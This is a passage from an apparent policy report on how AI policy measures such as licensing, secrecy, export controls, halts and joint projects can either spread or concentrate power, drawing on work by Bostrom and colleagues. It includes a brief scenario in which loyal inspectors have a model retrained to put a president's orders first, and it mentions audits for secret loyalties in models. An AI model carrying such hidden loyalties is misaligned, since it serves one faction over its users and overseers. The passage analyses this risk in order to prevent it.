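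Chesterman argues that major international institutions usually form only after a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. He counts the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, among the cases where governments acted faster, but they had clear evidence of the danger. An AI accident that did serious damage but left governments in charge might persuade them to act. A successful power grab would also be a crisis, but the people who carried it out would then decide which institutions followed.

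## Why the same policy can spread power or concentrate it

People who all want to prevent a power grab can still disagree about how to do it, because a policy that spreads power in one situation may concentrate it in another. A policy's effect can vary for three reasons.

- The effect can depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how far ahead the leading developer will get.
- It can depend on who applies the policy. An honest regulator and a president's ally could use the same powers very differently.
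- The goal or the wording can have several meanings, so two people may support the same sentence and want different things.

Research can reduce uncertainty about the facts, but it can't make a regulator honest or settle what a goal should mean.

### Six measures that can work both ways

The table combines the unknown facts with the question of who is in charge.

| Measure | Spreads power if | Concentrates power if |
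| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | Small developers can afford it, and an agency outside the president's control decides | Only large companies can afford it, or officials favour their allies |
| Secrecy | Thieves would otherwise pass the technology to someone more dangerous, and legislators and judges can still inspect it | The people inside the project are the main danger, and they decide who may look |
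| Duties to sell | Customers get the strongest models promptly and have enough chips to use them | The seller keeps most of the chips, or a government chooses the customers |
| Export controls | They stop a dictatorship from overtaking several countries that can check each other | They turn one country's small lead into a decisive one, or its leader trades exemptions for obedience |
| A halt | Inspectors can find secret projects, and many countries decide on exemptions | A secret project continues, or one or two governments decide on exemptions |
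| A joint project | One developer would otherwise get far ahead, and the members can block misuse | Several developers would have stayed close together, or one member controls the project in practice |

Whether the joint project reduces risk can depend on one unknown fact, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a small group has a 40% chance of taking permanent control if one developer gets far ahead, a 5% chance if several stay close, and a 15% chance under a joint project. If *p* is the chance that one developer would get far ahead without the project, the risk without it is 0.4*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which exceeds 15% when *p* is above about 29%. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about the project. Someone who puts *p* at 20% should oppose it, because the risk without it is 12%, while someone who puts *p* at 40% should support it, because the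 risk without it is 19%.

Now suppose one president could direct the project alone, and that this raises the project's own risk to 30%. The project would then be safer only if *p* were above about 71%. Giving the other members a real veto could therefore change this comparison more than a better forecast of the race would.

### What a $50 million licence would do

Suppose a government required a licence to train advanced models, and each developer had to spend $50 million on audits, security and lawyers to get one. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The licence would cost about 0.3% of that, but a start-up that had raised $100 million would have to spend half of it. If its staff and rented chips cost $10 million a month, a six-month wait for a decision would cost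 more than the start-up had left.

Fewer developers would then compete with Anthropic. At the frontier, this may matter less than it seems, because a start-up with $100 million could not afford the chips to train a leading model anyway. It would matter more if the licence also covered the smaller models that new companies usually start with.

The same licence would give the state power over Anthropic. If it covered models that brought in half of the company's revenue, losing it would cost $8.5 billion a quarter, 170 times as much as getting it. An independent agency could threaten to revoke the licence unless Anthropic accepted an audit for secret loyalties. But a president who controlled the agency could use the same threat to make the company drop its limits on military AI. Hegseth tried to do this by threatening Anthropic's contracts and failed.

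Charging fees in proportion to revenue, or paying for small developers' tests, would keep the market more open at some cost to larger companies or the public. Deadlines, published reasons and appeals to a court would make it harder for a president to misuse the licence, but they would also give a rich company more ways to delay a justified refusal.

The United States has no such licence. Its nearest equivalent is the voluntary early access in the executive order of June 2026. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that certain operators of critical infrastructure would also get this access, 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days. Early access helps those operators prepare for attacks, but it also lets whoever chooses them decide who gets a month's head start.

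### How a leader could use the fear of power grabs

A president could announce that the head of the leading AI company might be planning to seize power. The danger would be plausible, so legislators might let the president put inspectors inside the company. The president could then appoint loyal inspectors, who would examine the logs, declare several engineers security risks and suggest allies to replace them. The new engineers could train the model to give the president's orders priority, calling this protection against the company's head.

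Audits, logs and staff vetting are sensible defences against a power grab, but in this example they help the president carry one out, because nobody outside the president's circle chooses the inspectors or checks their work. A chief executive could misuse the opposite fear, citing the risk of a government takeover to justify hiding models from inspectors and giving the founders permanent control. A government that expects a foreign rival to dominate the world will likewise be tempted to speed up its own project and suspend the checks on it.

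A useful test is whether a leader would accept the same measure if opponents appointed half the inspectors. A president worried only about the company would lose little by agreeing. Refusing wouldn't prove bad intentions, because hostile inspectors might leak secrets or obstruct the work, but it would give legislators good reason to ask for other safeguards.

A body with rules about appointments also needs rules about dismissals. By law, no more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members may belong to the same party, but in March 2025 President Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members.

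### The vector field method

People who know the facts and trust the officials may still want different things. Bostrom and colleagues try to give advice that is useful to people with many different values, without choosing between those values. They look for ways superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are now.

How much importance someone should give economic equality in the special circumstances of superintelligence depends on both those circumstances and how much importance they give it today. Suppose a libertarian gives equality 2 points out of 10 and a socialist gives it 7. If superintelligence is a reason to add 2 points, they should move to 4 and 9. They would still disagree about how much equality matters, but both would give it more importance than they do today.

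The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence gave each ideology unrelated reasons to change, *f* would just be a list of separate answers. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, a race might give two countries stronger reasons to harm each other, but neither would want every country to attack more.

They arrive at twelve goals, and say that the list is probably incomplete.

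| Goal | Meaning | Why it matters more than usual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence arrives, soon enough for people alive now to benefit | It could bring enormous wealth and much longer lives |
| AI safety | AI behaves as its developers intend, and they have reasons to be careful | The risk of human extinction may not be very small |
| Conditional stabilisation | If failure to cooperate would otherwise cause a catastrophe, someone can prevent it in time | New technology could make it easy to destroy humanity |
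| Non-turbulence | Political systems keep order and adapt to change | Treaties and laws take years, while AI may change in months |
| Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets some of the gains | Most people will have no say in taking the risk |
| Epsilon-magnanimity | Causes that few people oppose get at least a tiny share of resources | A very rich society could satisfy many of them at little cost |
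| Continuity | Institutions remain stable, and concentration and permutation stay as small as possible | Both could become extreme |
| Mind crime prevention | Nobody mistreats digital minds that can feel | There could be vast numbers of them, and their suffering might be invisible |
| Population policy | Societies plan how many new minds to create | People could copy digital minds to win elections |
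| Wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers understand AI and can rethink basic assumptions | Old habits and rules may no longer fit |
| Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act quickly worldwide, or slow AI down until they can keep up | Events may outrun normal negotiations |
| Adaptability | Laws and norms can change with circumstances | Consent may mean little if AI can persuade people of almost anything |

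Mathematicians use the letter "epsilon" for a very small quantity. The idea is that in a very rich world, whether there is any generosity matters more than how much, because even 0.1% of that world's income could give everyone a good life.

Bostrom and colleagues don't list wide distribution of power as a separate item, but they do argue for it. They think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the expected number of lives is one in both cases. Someone should take the gamble only if they value controlling ten lives more than ten times as much as controlling their own. Nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, so most people have a reason to agree in advance that everyone will keep some power.

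This is a good argument for basic rights, but it doesn't rule out a very powerful ruler. A person could control their own home, work and beliefs while one government decided everything else. The argument is also about typical people, but those who become presidents or found AI companies may like power and risk much more than most.

### Preventing catastrophe without creating a ruler

The most serious conflict is between wide distribution of power and conditional stabilisation. Suppose AI discovered a weapon that could destroy humanity and that any small laboratory could build. Someone would have to find and stop every laboratory in the world that tried to build it. Bostrom and colleagues say this might take intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. They also mention deliberately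 giving one actor a decisive strategic advantage to use in such an emergency.

A body with enough power to stop every secret AI laboratory could also suppress any opposition party. It would need that power before an emergency began, and it might be the only body able to judge whether one had begun.

Dividing those powers among several countries would make abuse harder, but it would also make action slower and less certain. Suppose nine countries share control and decide independently, each with a 90% chance of agreeing to act in a real emergency and a 20% chance of agreeing to an abuse.

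| Countries that must agree | Chance of acting in a real emergency | Chance of an abuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 87% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 7 | 95% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 39% | Less than 0.001% |

With seven votes, the group would still act in most emergencies and would rarely abuse its power. A small world council could therefore meet both goals fairly well, provided its members judged independently and didn't all rely on the same AI system for evidence.

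A single ruler could also satisfy some of the other goals on the list. Bostrom and colleagues note that many influential groups with different values could secure epsilon-magnanimity, but so could one extremely powerful actor that happened to be generous. People who care mainly about poverty might accept either arrangement, but those who care about self-government would reject the single ruler because the ruler could stop being generous.

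Leaders must be able to change rules that no longer fit, but making rules easy to change also makes them easy for a would-be dictator to weaken. A constitution could let legislators update technical limits quickly while requiring a large majority to change who supervises the AI.

### Continuity and the people who have little

Continuity protects savings, contracts and political rights, but people with few of these have less to protect. Bostrom and colleagues recommend it only to those who dislike concentration or permutation (a reshuffling of who holds wealth and power), perhaps because they expect to lose from either. Someone with almost nothing might reasonably welcome permutation.

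Universal benefit reduces this conflict. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share its risks, so fairness requires that she also share the rewards. Economic growth could pay for this without taking much from anyone. Among the five actors from the start of the report, shares of wealth ranged from 8 for the poorest to 40 for the richest. If total wealth grew tenfold, and the actors divided 5% of it equally and the rest in the old proportions, the poorest would have 86 and the richest 390.

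But the poorest actor's share of the total would rise only from 8% to 8.6%. That share could be enough for food, medicine and housing, because these depend mostly on how much a person has. Influence depends more on how much a person has relative to others, so someone with 86 would still lose a lobbying contest against someone with 390. Under continuity, growth can therefore provide decent living standards but not a fair distribution of political power. Changing that distribution would take deliberate measures, such as equal votes in a joint project or strict limits on political spending.

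### One name for all AI

Even a clearly stated goal becomes ambiguous if people use its main word to mean different things. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order's instruction that agencies "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

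The order applies to official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It defines Super Intelligence as federal law already defines AI, covering machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that recommends films could therefore count as Super Intelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts stay as they are until someone changes them separately.

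*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The draft was due on November 28, and a change to the law could follow.

Other officials use different terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both names on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would use the new term only for language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it.

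The order came at a bad time for people who want to ban superintelligence, six days after Sanders and Casar proposed their ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the ban's target as one type of AI, but a reader who knew only the government's usage might think they wanted to ban AI that recommends films. Companies could exploit this confusion to make the bill look absurd.

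A broad definition would also give officials more power if Congress used it in a licensing law. Millions of ordinary programs would need licences, and because the agency couldn't check them all, officials could choose which companies to prosecute. Under a narrow definition, a company could insist that its system fell just short and didn't need a licence. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by listing measurable abilities and having independent testers decide borderline cases, but they would have to update the tests as AI improved.

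Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if AI helps a small group gain power, the group severely disempowers most people, and nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse the result. A company that dominated the market but obeyed elected governments would not meet this definition. By the time all three conditions were met, it would be too late to act, so a law meant to prevent extreme concentration should apply when a company has the means to dominate, even if it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

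### Acting before the answers are known

Governments may have to choose before they know how far ahead the leader will get or who will hold office next. They can reduce the harm from mistakes by putting time limits on new powers. For instance, a licensing agency's authority could end after two years unless legislators renewed it. But this uncertainty may lead companies to postpone expensive safety work in the hope that the law will lapse. Legislators can also get into the habit of renewing powers. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

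Time limits should apply to powers but not to the checks on them. If a court's veto over autonomous weapons expired unless legislators renewed it, a president could end the veto just by blocking the vote.

Reversible steps leave room to correct mistakes. For example, a developer can sell access to a model without releasing its weights. A government can switch off chips without destroying them, or buy a small stake in a company before deciding whether to nationalise it. However, a rival has little reason to trust a promise that the leader can easily reverse (the commitment problem). Reversible steps are therefore better for trying out domestic rules than for reassuring another country. Some steps are reversible in theory but not in practice, since a president who takes over an AI company for a year may gain the means to keep it.

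Governments could instead decide now how to respond to specific developments. For example, a law might require the leading company to share its internal models once independent tests showed that it was far ahead. This would provide some of the speed that Bostrom and colleagues want without giving anyone general emergency powers.

The main drawback of such triggers is that they will sometimes be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is pulling far ahead, and a test detects this 80% of the time but gives a false alarm 15% of the time when it isn't happening. The test would raise an alarm in 21.5% of cases (8% true and 13.5% false), so only 37% of alarms would be correct. An alarm should therefore lead first to something mild and reversible, such as an inspection. The test would also miss one real case in five, and companies would have a reason to hide their best results. METR's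 range for Anthropic's speed-up was so wide that a trigger set at twice the earlier pace might or might not have gone off.

Some measures are useful in most scenarios. Whistleblower protection, audits for secret loyalties and military systems that use AI from several developers would help whether the main danger was a company, a president or an alliance between them. They would also help whether the race was close or one competitor was far ahead, and they don't depend on a foreign government's cooperation. Better protection against the theft of model weights is nearly as useful, though the secrecy it requires could also protect insiders who are planning a power grab.

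These measures have smaller drawbacks than halting development or nationalising a company, but they still have some. Auditors need access to valuable secrets and might leak them. Armies that buy from several developers pay more and have to make different systems work together. Whistleblower protection becomes less useful as AI replaces the employees who might speak up. None of these measures would stop a developer whose lead grew overwhelming within months, so a government that relied on them alone would be betting that AI progress will leave time for stronger action.
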